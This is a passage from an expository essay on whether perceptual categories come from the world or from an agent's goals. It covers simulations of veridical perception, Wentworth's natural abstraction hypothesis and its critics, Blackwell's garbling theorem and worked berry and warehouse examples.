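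In their simulations, a resource came in eleven quantities and each agent saw two colours, as in Mark's. Each payoff function had a single peak, and the researchers excluded functions that only rose or only fell. In each of 100 rounds per generation, an agent chose among 2 to 11 quantities. It knew which payoff function applied, worked out which colour had the higher average payoff, and picked a quantity of that colour. It could choose a different colour when the payoff function changed, but its genes fixed which quantities looked red and which looked green. Agents with higher payoffs had more offspring, with occasional mutations.

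Berke and colleagues call a strategy veridical if it preserves order, so that everything red is smaller than everything green, or the reverse. They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each of nine numbers of payoff functions. The results included these:

| Number of payoff functions | Simulations in which the most common strategy was veridical |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
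| 2,000 | 97% |

Only about 1% of the possible colourings are veridical, so this couldn't have happened by chance. With 2,000 payoffs, 82% of all agents cut the scale once, with five quantities on one side and six on the other. Even with one payoff, a veridical strategy sometimes won, because a single cut was good enough when the payoff was higher at one end of the scale.

Counting payoffs understates the effect, because payoffs drawn at random are often similar. In a second set of simulations, Berke and colleagues gave agents only two payoffs and varied how much they overlapped. When the two were nearly identical, 90% of simulations ended with a nonveridical strategy. When they overlapped by about half, 91% ended with a veridical one, and when they overlapped by about a tenth, all of them ended with a veridical one. These payoff functions were generally less sharply peaked than those in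 the main simulations, so we shouldn't conclude that two different payoffs favor veridical strategies more than five random ones do.

It isn't surprising that two very different payoffs had this effect. If one need is best met near the bottom of the scale and the other near the top, the agent can use a single cut between them to know where to look for each. The most useful division then also happens to preserve the order. Berke and colleagues accept that the winners are still interfaces in Hoffman's sense, because they were selected only for their payoffs.

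### Which distinctions several needs require

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves a result that covers both sets of simulations. Suppose an animal has one fixed set of percepts for all its tasks, and f(w) is the value of state w in task f. The distance between two states is

σ²(w₁, w₂) = average over tasks of [ f(w₁) − f(w₂) ]²

An animal can merge two states without loss only if this distance is zero. In Mark's simulation, squares with 1 can and 9 cans were both worth 1, so a robot could safely see them as the same. Suppose that half the time the robot instead wanted as few cans as possible, and earned 10 minus the number on the square. The two squares would then be worth 9 and 1. The distance would rise to (0 + 64)/2 = 32, and the robot could no longer merge them without loss.

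Dalla Riva calls perception ecologically veridical if it keeps every distinction that the animal's tasks require. If the animal has too few percepts for this, the best division is the one that loses least, giving more weight to more common or more important tasks. Berke's agents with many payoffs probably had too few, because they had only two colours for eleven quantities.

An animal with only one need may still have to perceive more than payoff. Dalla Riva discusses a 2015 objection about animals that have to keep their bodies in balance. If an animal does best with 100 units of a nutrient, having 70 is as bad as having 130. If it perceived only how bad its state was, it couldn't tell whether to eat or to stop eating. Mark's robots didn't face this problem because they only had to collect cans.

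### Fixed senses and flexible categories

Berke's result also depends on agents being unable to change how they perceive the world when their goal changes. If they could, each goal could have its own interface, which is roughly what the theory of telic states proposes. Berke and colleagues think that human perception is mostly fixed. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look different in length even after you have measured them. Some researchers reported that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks, which would suggest that perception responds to what we are about to do. But the effect disappeared when later experimenters gave people another explanation for the backpack.

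This question is still controversial, as Berke and colleagues say, and their argument explicitly depends on the answer. Molinaro and Collins cite evidence that goals affect representations even in early visual areas of the brain. Both sides could be partly right, since an animal might have fixed senses but form flexible categories later in processing. The agents in Berke and colleagues' simulations are a simple example, because they always see the same colours but use them differently for each payoff.

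Even if every goal creates its own categories, an animal with many needs should have senses that serve all of them. In Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues' model, an agent can merge states that its senses distinguish, but it can't recover a distinction that its senses have removed. A hungry rat that becomes thirsty can therefore regroup its surroundings only if its senses supply the differences that matter for finding water as well as those that matter for finding food.

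Limited capacity therefore has opposite effects depending on how many needs an animal has. When it has one need, a shortage of percepts gives it a reason to discard the order of quantities. When it has many, the needs have to share the same percepts, which favours a general-purpose division. Berke and colleagues suggest that an animal able to perceive along more dimensions than it has tasks could give each task its own specialised percepts. They also think interface theory might be right about animals with few goals, such as dung beetles.

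### Quantities or categories?

Calling the winning agents veridical makes them sound more accurate than they are. An agent that sees 1 to 5 as red and 6 to 11 as green has one bit of information about a quantity with eleven possible values, so it can't tell 1 from 5. These simulations show that having many needs favours a coarse division that respects the order of quantities, not that it leads to accurate perception of them.

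Even this depends on nearby quantities having similar payoffs. If payoffs varied randomly from one quantity to the next, Berke and colleagues would expect no strategy to have an advantage. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (2020), which defends interface theory, proves that if every possible payoff function counts equally, almost none preserve structures such as order. For example, if eleven quantities have eleven different payoffs, only 2 of the 39,916,800 ways to arrange them always rise or always fall as the quantity increases. It argues that anyone who gives some functions more weight than others has to explain why natural selection would do so.

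Physics explains at least part of this, because two pools with nearly the same amount of salt will usually affect a frog's eggs in nearly the same way. This doesn't make payoffs rise or fall steadily as the quantity increases, so it doesn't help a realist with a single need. But it gives creatures with many different needs a reason to group neighbouring quantities together, and that reason comes partly from the world. This is only weak evidence against the no-objectivity claim, because the researchers built the similarity of neighbouring payoffs into their simulations.

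None of the simulations tests whether agents would find the right categories of objects. As in Crafter and MountainCar, the designers had already decided what there was to distinguish, in this case quantities on a scale. The boundary that evolved in Berke's simulations, between 5 and 6, doesn't match any natural division in the resource. It falls about halfway along a scale that ends at 11, and would presumably have been near 10 or 11 if the scale had ended at 21. Having many needs led agents to respect the order of the quantities, but the boundaries between categories still depended on which quantities they encountered.

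## Is pressure a natural way to summarise a gas whatever one cares about?

A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, but an engineer can usually describe it well enough by its pressure, volume and temperature. The same three numbers work for steam engines, lungs and weather. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that almost any agent would end up summarising a gas this way, because of how gases behave. If he is right, at least one way of ignoring detail comes from the world and not from the agent's needs.

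### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth explained his natural abstraction hypothesis in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). He thinks that the physical world has a broad class of summaries that many different kinds of agent would come to use, mostly the ones people already use, and that these summaries consist mostly of information that matters far from where it originates. Very little information qualifies, in his view, because very little of what happens in one small region affects distant ones.

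For example, someone across the room can describe a water bottle's position with three numbers and its orientation with three more. If the lid is loose, they need a few extra numbers. The motions of the bottle's individual molecules hardly affect anything outside it. In a short summary of the hypothesis, Wentworth argues that the world must often allow small summaries like this, or science couldn't work the way it does.

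He also argues from how quickly babies learn words. There are about 2^8,000,000 possible one-megabyte images, and a category like "apple" either includes or excludes each one. Learning an arbitrary category would take about that many labelled examples, but a baby often needs only one or two. So babies must already have a short list of possible meanings for a word. This doesn't show that the list comes from the world, because human babies also share their senses, their kind of brain and most of their needs.

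### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make the idea precise. A latent is a variable that an agent uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be two large samples of trees from one species, and let Λ be the species' typical genome. Λ is a natural latent over the two samples if

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ), and

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

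The first line, called mediation, means that once we know the genome, we can learn nothing more about one sample by studying the other. In the second line, H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about the genome that remains after we study the first sample. This condition, called redundancy, means that either sample is enough to work out the genome. Real trees meet both conditions only approximately. Single trees wouldn't work as the parts, because any one tree may carry unusual mutations.

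An agent can organise its knowledge around a natural latent without knowing the latent's value. For example, people could tell that the trees of a species had something in common long before anyone could sequence DNA. The whitebark pine grows as a sprawling shrub high on mountains and as an upright tree in milder places. Someone who looked only at overall shape would separate the two forms, but would struggle to explain everything else they share.

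Some systems have no natural latent. For example, three flips of a biased coin are independent once we know the bias, but one flip is not enough to estimate the bias. If we flip the coin 1,000 times and divide the flips into two batches of 500, either batch gives a good estimate, and the bias becomes an approximate natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may explain them with different latents. If Alice's latent is natural, she can calculate it from whatever latent Bob uses, as long as his also makes the two samples independent. This is because Bob's latent must then contain anything the samples have in common, which includes Alice's latent, since it can be worked out from either sample.

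No other kind of latent offers this guarantee. Bob could use either sample as his latent, because the two samples are independent given either one. Alice can therefore be sure of a translation only if she could calculate her latent from each sample alone, which is the redundancy condition. The theorem also holds approximately. If the samples are exactly independent given Bob's latent, and each sample leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most 2ε bits.

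Unlike bisimulation, this gives us a reason to prefer "ripe" to "odd" as a category of berries. As a real berry ripens, it softens, sweetens and smells different. Each of these changes is a clue to ripeness, and once we know how ripe the berry is, its softness may tell us little more about its smell. So ripeness is roughly a natural latent over the berry's features. Whether a berry was odd depended on three features that varied independently, so even someone who knew two of them would have had to guess whether it was odd.

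The theorem doesn't refer to goals, but it assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they observe into parts, and that both have some reason to model how the parts are connected. For example, someone who only wants firewood may never need to predict what one pine is like from another.

Many everyday categories also fit the definition badly. A single atom from a dog could just as easily have come from a cat, and so could most small clumps of atoms that contain no DNA. Wentworth accepts that requiring every part to reveal the category is too strict, and has been looking for a weaker condition that works.

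### Why so little information survives in a gas

A gas fits much better. In *The Plan* (2025), his yearly account of his research, Wentworth points out that every collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about how they are moving. If each collision makes the error 100 times larger, an error of one part in 10^20 grows to the size of the quantity itself after ten collisions. A molecule in ordinary air collides billions of times a second, so this growth takes a few billionths of a second. Making the first measurement 100 times more precise would delay it by one collision.

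The total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box survive because collisions don't change them. Wentworth concludes that after a short time, the best available predictions use only these three quantities, whether a human, a superintelligence or an alien makes them. For an ideal gas, pressure, volume and temperature contain the same information, since we can calculate either set of three from the other. Wentworth's telephone theorem generalises this to information that passes through many stages, like a message whispered down a line of people. Only what nearly every stage preserves will reach the end.

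The argument therefore supports using certain information about the gas, not pressure in particular. Temperature and density would describe the gas at any point just as well, because together they determine the pressure. The best summary also depends on which parts of the world we want to connect. If two gases push on opposite sides of a sliding, insulated piston, they settle at the same pressure but can keep different temperatures, so we can learn only the pressure of one gas from the other. If a fixed metal wall separates them, they settle at the same temperature but can keep different pressures.

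### The dispute about one particle

Martín Soto, another alignment researcher, suggested to Wentworth that pressure is useful only because people care about large-scale patterns. An agent that cared about the exact position of one particle would have no use for pressure.

Wentworth disagreed. Suppose the agent wants to predict the particle's position from measurements made some time earlier. That position is part of the later state of the gas, and pressure, volume and temperature already summarise everything the measurements reveal about that state. He allowed an exception for an agent that cares only about a very fine detail, such as the tenth binary digit of the particle's position. No measurement will help that agent do better than guessing, so it needs no summary.

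Soto replied that knowing the pressure doesn't help either. Every particle in the gas is in the same situation, so a high pressure doesn't change the chance that this one is on the left. We can sort the possible states of the gas by pressure or by the particle's position, but knowing a state's group in one sorting doesn't help us predict its group in the other.

Wentworth answered that agents' observations determine which states they can tell apart, and that agents can choose only how much of that information to throw away. Because of chaos, an agent would need extraordinarily precise measurements to predict the particle's later position better than it could from pressure, volume and temperature.

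Soto accepted this but pointed out that it makes the best summary depend on the observer. An agent with different sensors could tell different states apart and might need a different summary. He added that the summary may also depend on goals, if we want it to cover one particular variable instead of everything the agent can observe. Wentworth agreed with all of this.

Wentworth and Soto both seem to be right, because a summary can be complete and still contain nothing that a particular agent needs. Suppose an agent wins a prize if a marked molecule is in the left half of a sealed box, ten centimetres wide, an hour from now. Its best estimate of the chance of winning is 50%, whatever the pressure. Wentworth is right that no other practical measurement would improve this estimate, and Soto is right that the agent has no reason to remember the pressure. We would expect an agent with limited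 memory to use it for something else.

The answer also depends on how far ahead the agent needs to predict. At ordinary pressure, a molecule typically drifts only about a centimetre in a second, because collisions keep changing its direction. If the prize depended on where the molecule will be in one second, an agent that could see it now would benefit from tracking it. Wentworth's claim applies only to times that are far enough apart, and how far is enough depends on the variable. Collisions destroy information about a molecule's direction almost at once, but information about its rough position lasts much longer.

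Even this agent might find pressure useful. Molecules drift further in a thinner gas, so knowing the pressure would help it predict how quickly its last sighting of the molecule will go out of date.

### Sensors, computing power and goals

Harwood (2024) argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* that when agents share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the agents are similar. A system with a colour camera may form a category for "blue" that a system with a black-and-white camera can't. A spider couldn't form the category "Bulgaria" however many lectures on Bulgarian history it was exposed to. Harwood adds that if the natural abstraction hypothesis applies only to agents with similar sensors, environments, limits and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical agents use identical abstractions.

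To isolate the effect of goals, Harwood imagines a game on a board of 6 by 6 black or white pixels. An agent moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. One agent scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. With enough memory, it could store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels, but if it has to save memory, it will probably group them into "top half" and "bottom half". A second agent, identical except for its goal, scores points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the middle. Harwood expects it to group the pixels into "rim" and "middle".

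This illustrates the selection claim well, but we can't learn much about gases from it. The board starts in a random arrangement, so its pixels share no information for a natural latent to capture. Since the game's world has no groupings of its own, the agents' categories have to come from their scores.

In reply to Harwood, Wentworth said that agents don't need similar sensors to converge. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but they came to use both as their abilities grew. He thinks agents with very different sensors may need greater abilities before they converge. He also said that agents don't need similar goals, and that if agents with different goals failed to converge, this would be one of the clearest ways to refute the hypothesis. But he added that the goals have to reward fairly general abilities, and that the agents have to acquire those abilities.

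That condition makes the hypothesis harder to test, because its defenders can always say that an agent that fails to converge wasn't capable enough. But Wentworth also thinks that each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions, and he predicts that a weaker, narrow agent will typically use some of them and not others. If narrow agents used every possible blend of these abstractions, that would count against his view.

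Wentworth grants that an agent could in principle simulate everything in full detail without using abstractions. This would be correct but would take an enormous amount of computation. He expects correct reasoning that uses little computation to rely on natural abstractions, so an agent with no need to save computation might not use them.

The gas example is strong evidence that differences in computing power don't matter much, as long as the agent has enough to use the summary. Even an agent that could simulate every molecule would have to start from imprecise measurements, and its predictions would soon be no better than an engineer's. The evidence is nearly as strong that differences in sensors don't matter much. Agents whose instruments differ enormously in precision will end up with the same summary, because extra precision keeps their predictions accurate for only slightly longer. But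 an agent that can't detect pressure or temperature won't have that summary, and one with perfect measurements and unlimited computing power wouldn't need it.

The example shows less about goals. An agent whose goals concern the distant future of the gas has no reason to prefer a rival summary, since there is nothing else left to predict from. But an agent may have no reason to use the standard summary either. This is consistent with the selection claim, because goals still determine whether an agent keeps track of pressure. The example does count against the no-objectivity claim, because one of the summaries an agent could actually obtain contains everything that will help with later predictions, whatever the agent wants to predict.

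Harwood points out that objective abstractions could exist even if most agents never used them. General relativity might be the correct account of gravity, but an agent with no interest in gravity needn't discover it. So if agents failed to converge on the same categories, that wouldn't prove that all categories are equally good. Wentworth argues separately that capable agents will converge, because agents that may learn their goals late have reason to keep general-purpose information.

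### The charge of circularity

Soto also objects that it is circular to call any division of states natural. Saying that pressure matters because it helps us predict temperature, or whether a person could survive in a room, assumes that we already care about temperature or survival. A list of molecular positions doesn't by itself give us a reason to calculate the pressure. Soto suggests that we can measure pressure easily, and that it can kill us, because we are large-scale patterns ourselves. A universe that looks like pure noise to us might contain other patterns, as complex as we are, that would find plenty of order in it.

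One reply to Soto was that the world still limits which maps work. Pressure affects a great many things, while little depends on the location of a centre point of America defined to have half the population on each side. Soto answered that this argument is circular too, because the "many things" are divisions we have already decided to count. He thinks that if we counted every possible division, we could always find as many that depend on the centre point as on pressure.

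For example, there are 35 ways to divide eight equally common kinds of berry into two groups of four, and we can turn any of these divisions into any other by relabelling the kinds. So if every division counts equally, knowing whether a berry is ripe helps us predict exactly as many divisions as knowing whether it is odd.

But this count ignores how things change over time. Suppose again that a berry nearly always has the same colour as the one before it, and that its shape is random. If this berry is odd, the next is as likely to be even as odd. Colour stands out because one berry's colour predicts the next one's, and we can discover this without knowing what anyone wants. The total energy of a sealed gas stands out in the same way. If we labelled every possible arrangement of the molecules red or green by tossing a coin, the current label would be useless in practice for predicting the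 label a second later.

Some quantities in physics are more open to Soto's objection. Boltzmann's definition of entropy counts the arrangements of molecules that belong to the same large-scale state, and physicists first have to choose how finely to divide those arrangements. Calculating the total energy doesn't require such a choice.

A category can last a long time without being a good one. A log within three metres of the path today will almost certainly still be within three metres tomorrow. The redundancy condition is more helpful here, because almost any chip from a log shows that it is wood, but no chip shows how far the log is from the path.

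What lasts and what a chip reveals are facts whether or not anyone cares about them, though Soto could still ask why anyone should. He suspects that his objection may not matter much in practice. He suggests that we could call a summary natural if it works well for most observers and goals, and then the important question is how much they agree. He was pressing Wentworth partly because an AI with alien goals might form abstractions that people don't understand.

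### Why a bottle is a thing and half a bottle isn't

In *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations*, from November 2025, Wentworth asks why a water bottle seems like a natural thing to think about, while its left half seems less natural. One possible reason is that agents that want to communicate, or to keep their concepts usable as they learn more, should prefer concepts that carry over into other models of the world. Another is the structure of the environment, as when chaos destroys all information about a gas except a few quantities. The last is the structure of minds, since perhaps most of the ways a neural network could perform well at a task use the same internal representations, though Wentworth warns that this may not be true.

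He would like to show that all three approaches pick out the same concepts. For a gas, the translation and environment approaches both pick out temperature. It is a natural latent over well-separated regions of a gas in equilibrium, and it is one of the few properties that persist through the molecules' collisions. He has no comparable result about minds.

Natural latents suggest an answer to the question about the bottle. The bottle is rigid, so if we know its shape, we can work out where all its pieces are from the position and orientation of any one piece, in either half. A boundary down the middle would therefore leave out half of the pieces that share this information.

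More generally, Wentworth thinks many objects seem natural because their parts come to share a property. The parts of a pencil turn together, the cells of a squirrel have nearly the same genome, and the water in a cup has the same composition throughout. But different shared properties can give different boundaries. An acorn in a squirrel's cheek moves with the squirrel but doesn't share its genome. To predict where the acorn will be in a minute, we should group it with the squirrel, but to predict what it could grow into, we should group it with the oak. Both groupings reflect real patterns, and our purpose determines which we use.

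In an essay, Wentworth describes specialisation as another source of natural categories. Suppose a piece of plant tissue can provide 10 units of support, 10 units of light, or some of each. If a mixed piece provides only 3 of each, two mixed pieces give the plant 6 of each, and it does better with one specialist of each kind, which together provide 10 of each. If a mixed piece provides 7 of each, two of them give the plant 14 of each, so mixed pieces are better. This may be why a tree has separate wood and leaves, while a blade of grass both holds itself up and gathers light.

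Wood and leaves are different because the tree needs to hold up a canopy and gather light. A beetle looking for food and a hiker looking for fuel can both find the difference, although neither has those needs.

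## When would agents with different goals keep the same information?

A beetle and a hiker can both tell wood from leaves, but an agent with little memory needs a reason to record the difference. We can study this choice with a simple game. An agent sees the state of the world, x, but can keep only a short message about it, m. It then chooses an action, a, from the message alone. Its utility, U(x, a), measures how good that action is in that state, so it plays the same role as reward.

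*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) measures the value of a message by how much it improves the agent's choices:

value = average over m of [ best expected U given m ] − best expected U with no message

For the learner that needs nourishment, a message that records ripeness raises the average reward per berry from 0 to 0.5, while one that records colour doesn't raise it at all.

The game is trivial unless there are fewer messages than states and fewer messages than actions. Otherwise, the agent can record everything if there is a message for each state, or just the best action if there is a message for each action.

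### Every partition is best for someone

For any partition of the states into k groups, however strange, we can give an agent k actions, one for each group, and a reward of 1 for naming the state's group and 0 otherwise. If the agent's message records the group, it earns 1 every time.

If the agent uses a different partition with k messages, at least one message must cover states from two of the original groups. Any action the agent takes after that message will be wrong for some of those states, so it earns less than 1 on average. The original partition is therefore the single best one with k messages for this agent.

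This still holds if messages are random. If a state sometimes produces one message and sometimes another, the agent can do at least as well by always using the one that leads to the better action.

The result for two-way divisions of the berries therefore holds for partitions of any size in any world. In Harwood's game, for instance, there are about 34 billion ways to divide the 36 pixels into two groups, and each is the best division under some scoring rule. This proof refutes any claim about shared categories that is meant to hold for every possible goal.

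### What every agent would prefer

Some sources of messages are still better than others for everyone. One source is a garbling of another if we can produce its messages from the other's messages alone, perhaps by adding noise. For example, a report of a berry's colour is a garbling of a report of its colour and shape. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that source P is at least as good as source Q for every decision maker exactly when Q is a garbling of P. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) still describes this as the canonical way to compare how useful sources are.

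One direction of the proof is easy. If Q is a garbling of P, an agent with P can produce Q's messages itself and then act as it would have with Q.

For the other half, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* considers all the patterns of behaviour that P makes possible, where a pattern lists the probability of each action in each state. Suppose an agent with Q announces each message it receives. If an agent with P could produce the same pattern, it would be reproducing Q's messages, and Q would be a garbling of P. So if Q isn't a garbling of P, this pattern lies outside the set. An agent can mix any two patterns by tossing a coin, so the set is convex, and a flat surface can separate it from the pattern outside. The tilt of that surface gives a number for each action in each state. An agent with those numbers as its utilities does better with Q than with P.

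An exercise in the same text shows why we have to say "at least as good", because a second observation harms no agent but helps only some. Restated with berries, the exercise supposes that half are safe and half are poisonous, and that a sniff gives the right answer 75% of the time. An agent that only has to name the type is right 75% of the time after one sniff, and also after two independent sniffs, because it has to guess whenever they disagree. Another agent gains 1 from eating a safe berry and loses 5 from eating a poisonous one. It should leave the berry after one sniff that indicates it is safe, but eat it after two, because the berry is then 90% likely to be safe.

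If the messages come from sharp partitions, P is at least as good as Q for everyone only when P contains every distinction in Q. Containing more information isn't enough. Colour and shape together are two bits, but the learner that needs nourishment would rather have the one bit about ripeness. Blackwell's ordering can't rank two different partitions with the same number of groups. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls the ordering "quite demanding" because it leaves many pairs of sources unranked.

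Agents agree more easily on which information is better if we consider fewer goals. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) compares Blackwell's ordering with Lehmann's later one, which covers only problems where states and actions both have an order and higher actions work better in higher states. Choosing how many layers to wear as the weather gets colder is one such problem. Among the information sources it can handle, Lehmann's ordering ranks every pair that Blackwell's does, plus some others. So people who use thermometers only to decide how warmly to dress may all prefer the same thermometer, even if someone with a different kind of decision to make would prefer another.

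### Different goals in the same world

Blackwell's theorem lets utility depend on states and actions in any way. Agents that share a world often care about outcomes instead, and the world determines which actions lead to which outcomes. These agents can therefore agree much more about which information to keep.

Suppose a warehouse holds ten kinds of goods, and each agent wants one kind. The front door's code has four possible values and changes every day, and the door jams 1% of the time even when the code is correct. The back door has a separate code with five possible values and never jams. Each agent sees both codes in the morning and has one attempt to get in that evening.

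An agent with room for four messages should remember the front code, which gets it in 99% of the time. If it remembered the back code instead, it could cover only four of the five values and would get in 80% of the time. This is true whichever good the agent wants, so ten agents with ten different goals should all keep the same partition.

But an agent with room for five messages should remember the back code instead, because it always works. The two codes are unrelated, so a slightly more capable agent with the same goal keeps none of the information that the less capable one keeps.

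More memory can also lead agents with different goals to keep different information. Suppose someone bricks up the back door. Each day a guard at the front has one good, chosen at random from the ten, and gives it to anyone who knows the front code. An agent has time to try the door or the guard, but not both. With four messages, every agent should still remember the front code and use the door. With a fifth message, an agent that wants apples should use it to mark some of the days when the guard has apples, and an agent that wants bread should do the same for bread.

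These warehouses are contrived, so they show only that a world can lead agents with different goals to keep the same information, and that this may depend on how much the agents can remember. They don't show how often this happens in the real world.

### Learning the goal late

In the "Gooder Regulator" theorem, from Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), a single agent has a reason to prepare for many goals at once. It sees x and stores a message m before it receives y, which determines what game it is playing. It then chooses an action using m and y. Its payoff depends on the game, its action and some system s, about which x provided evidence. The agent has to store as little as possible while playing every game as well as it could have if it had kept all of x.

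For example, let s be whether a berry is ripe, and let x be everything the agent can see, feel and smell of it. From x, the agent can work out the chance that the berry is ripe. If a ripe berry is always worth 1 and an unripe one −1, the agent needs to store only whether that chance is above one half.

Now suppose the agent learns the penalty for eating an unripe berry only after it can no longer sense the berry. If the penalty turns out to be 4, it should eat a berry that is 90% likely to be ripe, for an expected gain of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. It should leave a berry that is 60% likely to be ripe, because eating it would lose 1 on average. So it needs different messages for these two berries, although it would have eaten both if the penalty had been 1. If the penalty could be any size, it needs to store the exact chance that each berry is ripe. It never needs more than that, so if one berry is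 60% likely to be ripe because of its smell and another because of its softness, the same message will do for both.

Wentworth's theorem generalises this. He calls a set of games sufficiently rich if any two observations that give different probabilities for s have different best actions in at least one game. The smallest adequate message then treats two observations alike exactly when they give the same probabilities for s. Separating such observations would waste storage, because the same action is best for both in every game, while merging any others would make the agent play at least one game worse.

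The message might be just a label, such as "type 3". The agent's rule for choosing actions could incorporate the fact that type 3 berries are ripe 60% of the time. So the agent as a whole has to contain the probabilities, but the message only has to indicate which ones apply.

The theorem applies only if information arrives in more than one round, since an agent that learns everything at once has nothing to store. Storing more information must also carry a penalty, or the agent could keep x itself.

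In his exchange with Soto about the gas, Wentworth used the theorem to argue that capable agents will converge. He compared the agent to someone playing a board game who finds out how to win only late in the game. Until then, the player benefits from gathering resources and information that would help under many winning conditions. Similarly, the agent has reason to learn many natural abstractions and to develop the ability to learn new ones as it finds out more about its goal.

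This is a good argument that some agents will keep more information than their present goal requires, which limits the selection claim, but it is a weaker argument that different agents will keep the same information. The theorem takes s as given, and s contains whatever the possible games are about. If all of one agent's possible games concern ripeness and all of another's concern colour, both can satisfy the theorem and store nothing in common. The theorem also describes a complete record, and doesn't determine what an agent should leave out if it lacks the memory for one. Such an agent has to merge situations that some game would require it to separate, and which ones it merges may depend on which games it thinks most likely.

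The argument also applies mainly to the period before the agent receives its goal. Afterwards, an agent with limited memory can discard what it no longer needs. If the goal depends on an unusual category, such as kosher meals, the agent may have to learn that category separately, however well it has prepared.

### One bit about three features

A calculation shows how uncertainty about goals affects an agent that can't store a complete record. Suppose each berry has a hidden type, ripe or unripe, with equal probability. It also has three yes-or-no features: whether it is soft, sweet and fragrant. Each feature matches the type with probability 0.9 (ripe berries are usually soft, and unripe ones usually aren't), and the features are independent once we know the type. An agent observes all three features, keeps one bit, and later has to say whether the berry has one of them, without knowing in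 advance which one.

If the agent keeps softness, it is always right about softness. It is right about sweetness when softness and sweetness both match the type or both fail to, which has probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The probability is the same for fragrance. If all three questions are equally likely, the agent is right with probability (1 + 0.82 + 0.82)/3 = 0.88.

Alternatively, the agent can record the majority, which is whether the berry has at least two of the three features. All three features agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73, and in that case the majority gives the right answer to every question. Otherwise one feature differs from the other two, and the majority gives the right answer to two questions out of three. Its overall accuracy is 0.73 + 0.27 × 2/3 = 0.91.

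We can compare this with a world in which there is no hidden type and each feature is an independent coin toss:

| World | Bit kept | Accuracy on softness | Accuracy on sweetness or fragrance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features cluster | softness | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Features cluster | majority | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Features independent | softness | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Features independent | majority | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

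An agent that is equally likely to face each question should keep the majority in both worlds. Keeping softness is better only if the agent thinks the question is more than 50% likely to be about softness, and this threshold is the same in both worlds. So uncertainty about goals favours a shared category whether or not the features are related.

If an agent keeps the majority but turns out to need softness, it loses 0.09 in accuracy when the features cluster and 0.25 when they are independent. Agents that would each prefer a category of their own can therefore share one with little loss of accuracy only when the features cluster.

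Uncertainty also doesn't determine a single best category when the features are independent. The agent could just as well record whether at least two of "soft", "sweet" and "not fragrant" are true of the berry, since this bit also lets it answer each question correctly 75% of the time. There are four equally good bits of this kind, and any two of them agree on only half of all berries, as expected by chance. Two agents with the same uncertainty about their goals could therefore end up with unrelated categories. When the features cluster, the bit with "not fragrant" has an average accuracy of only 85%, so both agents should keep the majority.

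Clustering makes agents' categories more alike even when each agent knows its goal and doesn't prepare for other goals. If one agent keeps only softness and another keeps only sweetness, their categories agree on 82% of berries when the features cluster, compared with half when they don't. But clustering isn't enough by itself, because an agent that will only ever need to know which side of the path a berry came from has no use for any of the clustered features.

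Convergence therefore requires that some features of the world go together and that, across the range of goals, agents may need several of those features. The majority bit is a toy version of what the philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall calls a categorical bottleneck, a category that serves agents with a wide range of aims and capacities.

### Many random goals for a reinforcement learner

Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, proves a related result about reinforcement learners that don't yet know their reward. The agent first explores without any reward and settles on a limited number of features. When given a reward function, it approximates that function as a weighted sum of its features and acts without further learning or planning. The problem is to choose the features that give the best average performance on rewards the agent hasn't seen.

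Ollivier considers three ranges of possible goals. In the first, the agent has to reach a randomly chosen state. In the second, every action in every state has a random reward. In the third, a few random rewards and penalties are scattered around the environment. The same features are best for all three, and they depend on how the environment works, the agent's exploration policy and the discount factor. In a deterministic environment, a very far-sighted agent should keep features that vary slowly across the environment, such as which end of a house it is in. An agent that values only its next reward should keep the finest local differences instead.

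The three ranges are more alike than they seem, which weakens this as evidence that very different goals can lead to the same features. Ollivier's result is an approximation for agents that stay close to their exploration policy. Under that approximation, average performance depends only on the average product of the rewards at each pair of places. Those averages are identical for the first two ranges. The third differs only by a constant factor and by a uniform reward that doesn't affect which action is best. If nearby places tended to have similar rewards, the averages would change and other features might be best.

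### Who decides which goals count?

Counting every possible goal equally doesn't remove the need to choose a range of goals. If all states are equally likely, it makes any two partitions with the same group sizes equally good, for the same reason that counting every division made "ripe" no better than "odd". Ollivier's ranges avoid this because his agents act over many steps in a particular environment, which makes some states more closely connected than others. But he still had to decide how to spread the rewards, and he based this on where the exploration policy goes, so two agents that explored differently could need different features.

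The world may rule out some goals, but it leaves plenty that favour strange categories. Harwood suggests in *Abstractions are not Natural* that someone could try to prove that an agent can't pursue a goal any better than chance unless we can state the goal in terms of natural abstractions. Something like this is true of the gas, where an agent that cares about the tenth binary digit of a particle's position can do nothing useful about it. But it isn't true of the berries, because an agent that wants berries with an odd number of the features ripe, red and round can easily collect them.

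Alex Altair, another alignment researcher, suggested to Harwood that small changes in an agent's goals might produce only small changes in its abstractions, so that only a very contrived goal would lead to very strange ones. This can fail when an agent's memory is limited. Suppose two features are independent and an agent can keep one bit. If it thinks it is 51% likely to need the first feature and 49% likely to need the second, it should keep the first. If we swap the probabilities, it should keep the second instead, so its category changes completely. But using the other category would lower its accuracy by only 0.01. Altair's suggestion may work better as a claim about how well agents with similar goals could use each other's categories.

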